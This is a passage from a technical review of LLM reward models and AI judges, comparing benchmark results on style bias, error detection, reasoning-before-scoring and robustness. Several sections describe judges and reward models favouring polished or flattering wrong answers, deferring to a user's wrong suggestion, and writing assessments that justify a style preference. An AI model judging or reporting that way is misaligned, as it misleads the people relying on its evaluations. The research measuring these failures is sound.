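| V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| V2-Qwen3-4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 0.47 | 1.02 |
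| V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.23 | 1.87 |

The 40M version is an experimental release. Its training data also included pairs that the curation had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

The smallest model roughly matches a 70-billion-parameter one on all three measures. Larger models in the same series detect more errors and have a somewhat weaker style preference. The big difference, though, is between two models of the same size, V2-Qwen3-8B and V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They had the same training data and objective, but their Hard accuracies are 70.1% and 86.5%. Their style preferences are nearly equal, and almost all of the gap comes from $d$. The Llama version also leads by 3 to 8 points on the paper's other six benchmarks, so its advantage isn't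 limited to RM-Bench. The starting model evidently matters, but these results don't show why Llama worked better than Qwen.

The improvement since 2024 may be slightly smaller than it looks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists a Hard accuracy of 62.8% for InternLM2-20B-Reward, while Liu and colleagues list 50.7%. Weighting Liu and colleagues' domain results by the number of prompts gives about 62%, so the newer table probably uses that weighting for at least some models. With this weighting, the leading 2024 model's score rises from 46.6% to about 51%, and the improvement to 86.5% is about 35 points instead of 40.

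The paper doesn't break down the new models' RM-Bench results by domain, so their ability to judge code is uncertain. If the four domains count equally, a model with an average Hard accuracy of 86.5% could score as low as 46% in code, and one with 93.5% as low as 74%. JudgeBench, a collection of pairs built from difficult questions with verifiable answers, provides some evidence. V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct answer in 78.6% of its coding pairs and V2-Qwen3-0.6B in 59.5%. JudgeBench doesn't control for style, so these figures are more comparable to Normal than to Hard accuracy. They suggest that the larger model detects many more programming errors than the models of 2024 did.

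#### The record in 2026

Comparisons published in 2026 still show V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the strongest standard release among models that score answers directly. In March, Fein and colleagues reported that it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed it as the best learned scalar model on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. In September, Wang and colleagues reproduced the 2025 RM-Bench comparison, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 series was still at the top.

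In November, Chen and colleagues reported an RM-Bench average of 75.7% for a reward model that writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. That was higher than any model in their comparison that scores answers directly. But the direct-scoring models they included were all older, with averages no higher than 68.3%, and they left out V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 92.8%.

The nine-billion-parameter baseline of Wang and colleagues, trained on the preference pairs behind the revised 2024 Skywork models, has a Hard accuracy of 42.4%. The 27-billion-parameter model trained on those pairs scored 42.1%, so tripling the size made no visible difference here. But a model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 54.8% when trained on the new data.

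### RewardBench 2

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from real, previously unreleased conversations with chatbots. They checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. The benchmark's six parts cover factuality, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic (called Focus) and questions with several equally good answers (called Ties). Outside Ties, a reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

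As with RewardMATH, the format itself lowers the scores. A model that wins 90% of individual comparisons would win three out of three independent ones only 73% of the time. That could account for much of the roughly 20-point drop that Malik and colleagues found from the original RewardBench to RewardBench 2.

The Factuality part has 475 prompts. Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from various language models, and others from models they had told to make subtle mistakes. Two language models independently judged each answer's accuracy, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only when both agreed. This is cheaper than expert checking, but if both judges miss an error, the answer is labelled correct. A reward model that missed the same error would then get credit for preferring that answer.

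| Reward model | Factuality | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3% | 76.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 84.1% |
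| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 87.9% | 86.5% |

The 40M version has the highest average of these models. It also scores higher than the best system in *Skill-RM*, which averages 85.0% and uses a 27-billion-parameter language model to reason about the answers.

A Factuality score of 84.6% corresponds to winning between 85% and 95% of individual comparisons, depending on how often the model's failures occur on the same prompts. But these comparisons are not conflict pairs, because nobody gave the wrong answers a better style. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the correct answers use Markdown headers more often. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a model detects factual errors than of whether style overrides them.

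Larger models detect errors better in these results. Among the Qwen3-based Skywork models, which share their training data, Factuality rises from 58.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 65.8% at 1.7 billion, 77.3% at 4 billion and 79.8% at 8 billion. Of the two models marked RB2, which Malik and colleagues trained, the one with 70 billion parameters scored seven points higher than the one with 8 billion. A plausible reason is that larger language models have learned more facts before preference training begins.

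The differences between domains resemble those in RM-Bench. V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 96.7% on safety and 77.6% on maths. Its lowest score, 66.2%, is for precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Checking that a response follows this instruction takes no outside knowledge, but the model has to inspect every word. Among the earlier models in the paper that score responses directly, none got above 45% on precise instructions.

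### What a single score can do

V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct answer first in 86.5% of RM-Bench conflict pairs, although it has the same kind of output and training objective as the models that failed in 2024. Like other models that score answers directly, it gets one pass over the text, can't look anything up, and has to combine correctness and style into one number. Its result is strong evidence that these constraints don't generally prevent such models from reliably ranking a plain correct answer first.

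It also managed this while still preferring the more elaborate style, because its $d$ is about four times its $b$.

But good data won't necessarily produce the same result from every starting model. The Qwen3-based model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, chose the polished wrong answer 30% of the time. Even the better model chose the wrong answer in about one in seven conflict pairs, and there is little evidence on code. A later section covers whether high scores hold up on new pairs and other styles.

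## Whether reasoning before scoring helps a model see the error

A reward model that can't find the bug in a program can judge the program only by its style. Most of the models tested on RM-Bench in 2024 came close to doing this with code. A reader can find the bug in the rounding prompt described earlier only by remembering how Python's built-in function rounds halves and working through an example. A generative reward model can do that in writing before it gives a verdict.

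### How a generative reward model learns from preference pairs

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a family of these models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model reads a prompt and two answers, writes an assessment and names the better answer. Its instructions are to classify the prompt first. If the prompt needs maths, code or several steps of reasoning, the model solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For conversation, including factual conversation, it writes a weighted list of criteria and judges the answers against them.

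Training has two stages. First, a stronger model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes assessments of about 8,700 pairs, and the reward model learns to imitate them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model writes several assessments of each pair. Each gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the preference label and −1 if it doesn't, and training makes assessments that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depends only on the verdict, so careful and careless assessments get the same reward if they pick the same answer.

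This could help with maths and code because solving the problem predicts the label better than length or formatting does. But a model can still get some reward by following style. If the more polished answer is the chosen one in 60% of training pairs, a model that always picks it receives an average reward of 0.2 per pair. The imitation stage can also teach errors, because the stronger model had to justify whichever answer was labelled as preferred. Wherever a label was wrong, the reward model learned from a defence of the worse answer.

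Some RM-R1 models skip the imitation stage and go straight to reinforcement learning. They start from Qwen models that had already learned to reason at length from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### Scores by domain

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, which is designed to save computation by reasoning about only some inputs. It first samples five quick answers and accepts the most common one if at least four agree. Otherwise it generates several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best.

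The table compares E-GRM with RM-R1 on RM-Bench. It also includes a direct-scoring model from 2024, whose training data overlaps with RM-R1's.

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (direct) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| RM-R1 32B, with imitation stage | 75.3% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 93.9% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% |
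| E-GRM 32B | 75.6% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 94.2% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 70.7% |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% |

The best RM-R1 model scores 31 points higher than the direct model in maths and 20 points higher in code, but only 5 points higher in chat. It is four times as large as the direct model, so reasoning may not account for all of these gains. Every E-GRM figure is within 0.3 points of the RM-R1 model in the row above it. E-GRM's advantage is therefore that it uses less computation, and its 70.7% Hard accuracy isn't an improvement in judgement.

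J1, another model family from 2025, also learned to reason about answers through reinforcement learning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists RM-Bench averages of 73.4% for J1's 8-billion-parameter version and 82.7% for its 70-billion-parameter version. Taking the majority of 32 sampled verdicts raised the larger model's accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7% on PPE Correctness, a test in which one answer is unambiguously correct. So most of the model's mistakes must recur from one sample to the next.

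Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores answers directly, did better on RM-Bench than all of these generative models and has a Hard accuracy of 86.5%. But it was trained on far more pairs than they were, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### One model with and without reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, which compares quick and reasoned verdicts from the same weights. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs to name the better answer in its first token, using a form of the Bradley–Terry objective. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the same model to reason when the word "tie" follows the prompt.

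| RM-Bench | Quick verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Maths | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Code | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Safety | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Easy | 79.4% | 89.5% |
| Normal | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| Hard | 81.5% | 87.4% |

Reasoning improved accuracy by 14 points in maths and 11 in code, but by little more than a point in chat and safety. Accuracy also rose when the styles matched, which suggests that the model was finding more errors. The method for separating the two preferences supports this, since the response to correctness, $d$, rose from 0.85 to 1.17, while the style preference, $b$, stayed close to zero (−0.04 and 0.05). Because the model had almost no style preference to begin with, the experiment can't show whether reasoning would reduce a strong one.

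Reasoning corrected a wrong quick verdict in 12.0% of comparisons but changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 4.2%. Both verdicts were wrong in another 7.8%.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Wu and colleagues' model start from models of the same family and size. The Skywork model scores answers directly and was trained on over a thousand times as many pairs, but its Hard accuracy is 70.1%, compared with 87.4% for the reasoned verdicts of Wu and colleagues' model. Reasoning may therefore make up for a lack of training data. Wu and colleagues' model is also given both answers at once, which probably makes small differences easier to spot and could explain why even its quick verdicts reached 81.5%.

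### JudgeBench

JudgeBench contains difficult questions with verifiable answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The table combines results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* and Wu and colleagues. Published averages often give the four domains equal weight, although the percentages are consistent with different numbers of pairs in each: 154 for knowledge, 98 for reasoning, 56 for maths and 42 for coding. The last column gives every pair equal weight instead.

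| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Maths | Knowledge | Mean of domains | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 59.5% | 75.0% | 50.6% | 59.8% | 57% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 69.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 71% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 89.8% | 100% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 86.2% | 81% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 73.8% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 72% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 76.6% | 80.0% | 79% |
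| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 78.6% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 79.9% | 83.4% | 82% |
| Fast-slow model, quick verdict | 58.6% | 67.9% | 78.4% | 62.6% | 66.9% | 65% |
| Fast-slow model, after reasoning | 77.6% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 61.9% | 75.7% | 72% |

The overall ranking of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and the experimental 40M model depends on how the scores are averaged. When each domain counts equally, o3-mini leads by 86.2% to 83.4%. But across all 350 pairs, the 40M model picked the correct answer 286 times and o3-mini 283 times.

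Reasoning helped much more in the reasoning and coding domains than in knowledge. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20 points in reasoning and 17 in coding, but less than 5 in knowledge. Reasoning before the verdict gave the fast-slow model 19 points in reasoning and 13 in coding, while its knowledge score fell slightly. The 40M model beat o3-mini by 12 points on knowledge without writing anything. Its training pairs may have contained relevant facts, though style or other clues may also have helped.

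The o3-mini results date from 2025, and reasoning models have since become much better at maths and code, so newer judges of this kind could score higher. The gain on knowledge questions is more likely to stay small, because thinking longer doesn't supply a fact that the model never learned.

J1 did much worse than o3-mini, scoring 42.0% with 8 billion parameters and 60.0% with 70 billion. A model can score below the 50% expected from guessing if it fails to choose between answers. Wu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained without the quick-verdict stage often picked no clear winner on JudgeBench.

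### When the assessment follows style

A written assessment can also give a model more opportunity to justify a preference for style. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, not specially trained as judges. Most comparisons used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have been preferred. The researchers then padded one version with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone, and measured how many verdicts moved towards it.

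Padding moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the longer summary when the judges gave a direct verdict, and 9–14% when they first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. An assertive tone had similar effects. Padding can look like completeness and confidence can look like accuracy, so a judge may use the criteria to justify a preference based on style.

A third procedure largely prevented this. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes. Under this procedure, padding and assertive wording changed no more than 2% of verdicts. However, it produced more ties, which were the right verdict here but would be wrong if one answer contained an error. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they didn't test whether the judges could find errors.

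### Training the assessment as well as the verdict

Two papers from 2026, both with Qiyuan Chen as first author, tested whether rewarding only the verdict makes assessments worse. Both started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A much larger model wrote example assessments, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the label. They used reinforcement learning on 5,000 further pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

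In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues added two kinds of supervision to a reward model that lists criteria, says which answer is better on each, and then gives a verdict. The model earns extra reward when its judgement on a criterion matches that of a separate four-billion-parameter model, which judges the answers on one criterion at a time without seeing the other criteria or the verdict. The reward model also learns to choose better criteria, using a reference list that is available only during training.

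Chen and colleagues compared versions with and without each addition on HelpSteer3, a dataset with detailed human feedback. Another language model turned that feedback into reference judgements and compared each version's assessments with them.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Correct judgements on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 74.9% | 54.3% |
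| Verdict and reference list | 75.6% | 56.5% |
| Verdict and separate judge | 76.2% | 63.4% |
| All three | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the verdict made verdicts more accurate but the judgements behind them less accurate. Compared with verdict-only training, using both additions improved the judgements by 11 points and the verdicts by less than 2. The gain on RM-Bench was smaller still, from 73.2% to 74.0% for the smaller model. Better judgements don't necessarily lead to much better verdicts. The separate judge also needed training for its task. A 32-billion-parameter model without that training was less useful than the trained one with 4 billion.

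Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, focused the assessment on the differences that should decide between two answers. Their model, RightDiff, lists the differences and classifies each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers and gives a verdict. The larger model that prepared the examples wrote its criteria from the list of differences without seeing the full answers or the label, which left less room to choose criteria that favoured a particular answer.

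During reinforcement learning, another model scores how well the listed differences and criteria match reference evidence from the example assessments. The reward is this score if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives results for the larger model, and the last column shows the percentage of correct verdicts that the model reached without the reference evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdicts without the evidence |
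|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Verdict and evidence rewards added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| Verdict and evidence rewards multiplied | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Adding the rewards worked less well than multiplying them because the model could still get some reward for sensible comments followed by a wrong verdict. Without a limit on how many claims counted, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences instead of 3.3 and scored 75.2% on RM-Bench.

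When the model was rewarded only for its verdict, accuracy rose on RewardBench but fell by 1.7 points on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct and the wrong answer equally often. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to rely more on style. But the drop was small, and the same kind of training raised the RM-Bench score in the other paper, from 72.1% to 73.2% for the smaller model. Neither paper reports hard accuracy, which would help show whether the model relied more on style.

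The fall from 21.6% to 5.1% partly reflects what the training rewarded. A model may also have a valid reason that the reference evidence omits. On HelpSteer3, with references from a different language model, the figure still fell from 22.5% to 4.6%. The results suggest that supervision can make assessments match the evidence better, though language models prepared the references in both papers.

Listing differences may be less effective than solving the problem. RightDiff's larger model scored 75.9% in maths and 63.2% in code on RM-Bench, while the fast-slow model, also built on Qwen3-8B, scored 89.4% and 75.8%. The two models also differ in their training data and in how long their outputs can be, so the format may not be the only cause of the gap.

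### Choosing between a score, reasoning and outside evidence

Reasoning before scoring is slow. Wu and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for a verdict without reasoning and 27 seconds for one with it, processing one pair at a time on a single graphics processor. Picking the best of 16 answers through 15 such reasoned comparisons in sequence would take nearly seven minutes. A developer can accept that delay when labelling a small dataset, but seldom when training a policy model on millions of answers.

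Limiting reasoning to uncertain cases saves time and computation. In E-GRM's tests on maths problems, it cut computation by about a third and average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%. The fast-slow model reasons only when its first-token probabilities show low confidence. On RM-Bench, this cut average time from 25 to 16 seconds and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

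Under the confidence rule, a model may confidently prefer a polished wrong answer and so never check it. Across three tests, Wu and colleagues counted 1,523 wrong quick verdicts that reasoning would have corrected, and the rule missed only 64 of them. It might miss more when a model has a strong style preference, so developers should measure its misses on conflict pairs separately.

The kind of error matters more than the average score when choosing a method. Reasoning helps when the prompt and the answers contain the information needed to find the error, as with a faulty calculation, an invalid step or a program that the judge can trace step by step. If a reference solution or unit tests exist, using them usually takes less computation and is more reliable than having a model work out the answer again.

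A wrong date or a misnamed physical effect is different, because a judge that doesn't know the fact can write a plausible defence of either answer. The judge needs a search engine or a trusted reference. The human annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to search when checking facts and have a language model run the code when checking programs.

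## Checking that a good score holds on new pairs and new styles

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks the correct answer first in 86.5% of RM-Bench conflict pairs. To find out whether it would do as well on other pairs, a tester can change four things:

- The prompts can be new, so that the model did not train on them and its developers did not use them to choose between versions.
- A different language model, or a person, can write the answers.
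- The wrong answers can contain kinds of error that the earlier test lacks.
- The polished answers can be polished in some other way, such as a confident tone or a list of citations.

A high RM-Bench score leaves all four open because the prompts come mostly from public collections, GPT-4o generated most of the answers and errors, and the styles differ only in length and Markdown.

### Overlap with the training data

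*Skywork-Reward-V2* used preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, so some pairs could easily have shared prompts with public tests. According to the appendix, the team removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in one of their test sets. A prompt shorter than 13 words can't match under this rule. They also ran a stricter check, which looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompt and both answers. Neither check would catch a reworded maths problem.

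Later filtering by Liu, Miao and colleagues gives some idea of how common overlap is. They started with the 80,000-pair collection that also supplied the first data for Skywork-Reward-V2. They removed pairs that had the same prompt as an item in their three test sets, which included RM-Bench, or shared 13 consecutive words with one. This removed 10,154 of 77,004 usable pairs, or 13%. They don't say how many of these matched RM-Bench, and a shared run of words may be a stock instruction. These matches also don't show that the V2 models trained on test prompts, because the models' developers used their own filter. The revised 2024 Skywork models did train on this collection, but their Hard accuracies of 42% and 49% suggest that any overlap helped them little.

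Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. The Skywork team tracked the average score on six public tests, including RM-Bench, while working on an early version of their data. RewardBench 2, which uses mostly unreleased prompts, did not exist yet. V2-Llama-3.1-8B's score of 84.1% on that test is therefore better evidence of how the model performs on new prompts than its RM-Bench result.

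### Padding, hedging and a different writer

Fein and colleagues tested three V2 models, the eight-billion-parameter RB2 model and an older DeBERTa-based reward model from 2023. In the maths experiment described earlier, a Llama model padded correct solutions to almost three times their original length. In a second experiment, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answers to four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above a wrong one. The hedging column averages the results from the four question sets, with each set weighted equally.

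| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Hedged correct answer | Points lost through hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 40% | 9.4 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 52% | 22.6 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 46% | 27.1 |

The DeBERTa model scored about as well as chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and it scored well only when the correct one was longer. Padding the correct solution lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. All four still preferred it more often than not, but the RB2 model preferred the shorter wrong solution 44% of the time, up from 19%.

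Across the answers in RewardBench 2, however, all five models, including the newer ones, tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.27 for V2-Llama-3.1-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of this correlation arises because some prompts need longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

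On RM-Bench, V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats V2-Qwen3-8B by 95.0% to 85.7% when styles match, but on these grade-school problems it loses by 75.2% to 84.9% (first column of the table). Its 95.0% is an average over four equally weighted domains, so it must have scored at least 80% in maths, even if it was perfect in the other three. It therefore did worse on grade-school problems than on the harder ones in RM-Bench. The prompts, the writer and the errors all changed together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. V2-Llama-3.1-8B started from the same Llama model that made these errors, which might explain its trouble with them, but the RB2 model has the same starting point and scored 81.2%.

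Hedging lowered the five models' test scores by 22.6 percentage points on average. V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. Fein and colleagues argue that a model able to do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. The newer models also mostly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer in at most 10% of cases on each of the four question sets. These answers are only a sentence long, so the hedge makes up much of the text. Hedging may matter less in a long answer.

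They also found signs that scores depend on which model wrote the answer. For 4,800 answers by 24 language models, they measured how much more likely each answer was under one model than under a panel of others. This relative likelihood correlated with the reward models' scores at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for some pairings. The correlation may not all be bias, since an answer that resembles a better model's work may be better, but it is a reason to test reward models on answers from different writers.

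Changing the prompt can also change which answer a reward model prefers. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's answer in between 24% (V2-Qwen3-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases, and V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so in 31%. The order of the options in the question had a less consistent effect. Moving the correct option from first to last changed V2-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 24 points in grade-school maths, but by about 3 points or less in the other three question sets.

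### Adding one style at a time

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of styles with a set of pairs called JudgeBiasBench. They started from HelpSteer3 pairs, in which people had marked the better answer. For each of seven styles, a language model rewrote both answers, removing the style from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it agreed with the human label. This left 291 to 397 pairs per style. Two people checked 100 of them and found that the rewriting had added the intended style in 95% and that the better answer was still better in 97%.

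Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before}}$$

The rate excludes pairs that the model got wrong from the start, which is meant to separate a style preference from a failure to identify the better answer. The table gives the rate for six of the seven styles. Zhou and colleagues prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, two general language models from 2025, to act as judges.

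| Model | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Citations | Flattery or agreement | Specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 18.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 7.9% |
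| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 5.6% |

The V2 models' good results on RM-Bench carry over to several styles that RM-Bench leaves out. Assertive wording and citations changed few of their verdicts, while formatting, which RM-Bench tests, changed the most. Accuracy on the original pairs would not have predicted this, because the RB2 model and V2-Llama-3.1-8B were almost equal there, at 83.1% and 83.0%. Over all the styles and identity statements in the test, the RB2 model's sensitivity rate was 23.3% and V2-Llama-3.1-8B's was 11.4%.

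The rate counts only verdicts that went from right to wrong, and some of those would change after any rewriting. For V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. A statistical test could not rule out that the two directions were equally common. For the RB2 model, the counts were 588 and 161 and accuracy fell to 68.9%, so it clearly has a style preference. These results may understate the effect, because the filter kept only pairs where a strong model could still identify the better answer after the rewriting. To measure how often rewriting alone changes a verdict, a tester could have a model paraphrase both answers without adding any style.

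The low rates for assertive tone seem to conflict with the hedging results of Fein and colleagues. The most likely reason is answer length. When two answers are each one sentence long, a hedge may be the most noticeable difference between them, whereas two HelpSteer3 answers often differ in many other ways. A test of confidence should therefore include both short and long answers.

### Rewording the input

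A reward model's preference between two answers should not change when an answer is paraphrased, which keeps its meaning, or when the same irrelevant sentence is added to the end of both, which leaves the better answer better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made both kinds of change to the inputs of RewardBench. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy even after small edits. In some cases accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, so those edits must have pushed the models towards the worse answers.

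*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reuses the *reWordBench* test and sorts its edits into three groups, one of them for code, maths and safety prompts. The results for paraphrases are the hardest to interpret, because language models wrote the paraphrases. According to the limitations section of *reWordBench*, the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

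Paraphrasing had a small effect in *Personalized RewardBench*, but that experiment used different prompts and only one kind of rewording, so it doesn't show that other edits are harmless.

### Searching for styles that nobody has listed

All these tests start from a list of styles that someone thought of. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for other biases. They studied language models acting as judges and began with seven known biases. A second, larger model, the teacher, rewrote the wrong answer in each RewardBench pair to appeal to one of those biases. When the judge picked the rewritten answer, it had to explain its choice and then expand on its reasoning. The teacher read these explanations, suggested what else might have influenced the choice, and merged similar suggestions.

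To test a suggested bias, the teacher rewrote the wrong answers in JudgeBench to fit it. If the judge then made more errors, the bias was added to the list and the search started again, for up to four rounds. The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match the wording of a source. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points.

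Lai and colleagues probably counted too many biases. A suggested bias passed if it increased errors at all, so one with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. They also measured the 6.9 points on the same JudgeBench pairs they had used to select the biases, which tends to inflate the result. Anyone who uses the method should confirm each bias on a separate set of prompts.

Length may also explain more than Lai and colleagues conclude. On RewardBench, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when they cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length. For a Mistral judge, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Shortening the answers removed most of the increase, though Lai and colleagues take what remained as evidence that length is not the main cause. Cutting off the end of an answer may also have removed the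 sentences that biased the judge, so this check can't show whether length is the main cause.

Rewriting may have accidentally corrected some wrong answers, but too few to explain the extra errors. The share of pairs in which both answers reached the same result rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

Lai and colleagues then built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten biases they had found in a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the test's 1,178 pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. As with LLMBar, filtering exaggerates the failure rate, because Lai and colleagues kept only pairs that another language model had got wrong in both orders. But the result suggests that a search on a small model can find weaknesses in larger ones.

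Reward models that output only a score can't explain their choices, so the method needs a change for them. The teacher could instead read pairs the model ranked wrongly and suggest what the answers the model preferred have in common.

### Pairs from real votes

A tester can also look for conflicts in answers that people have already compared, without rewriting any. Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 public votes on chatbot answers. They kept English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. From these they drew 1,000 pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. The table shows how often five unedited reward models agreed with the voter, next to their accuracy on the conflict pairs of RM-Bench and the seven rewritten styles of JudgeBiasBench.

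| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | JudgeBiasBench, rewritten | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

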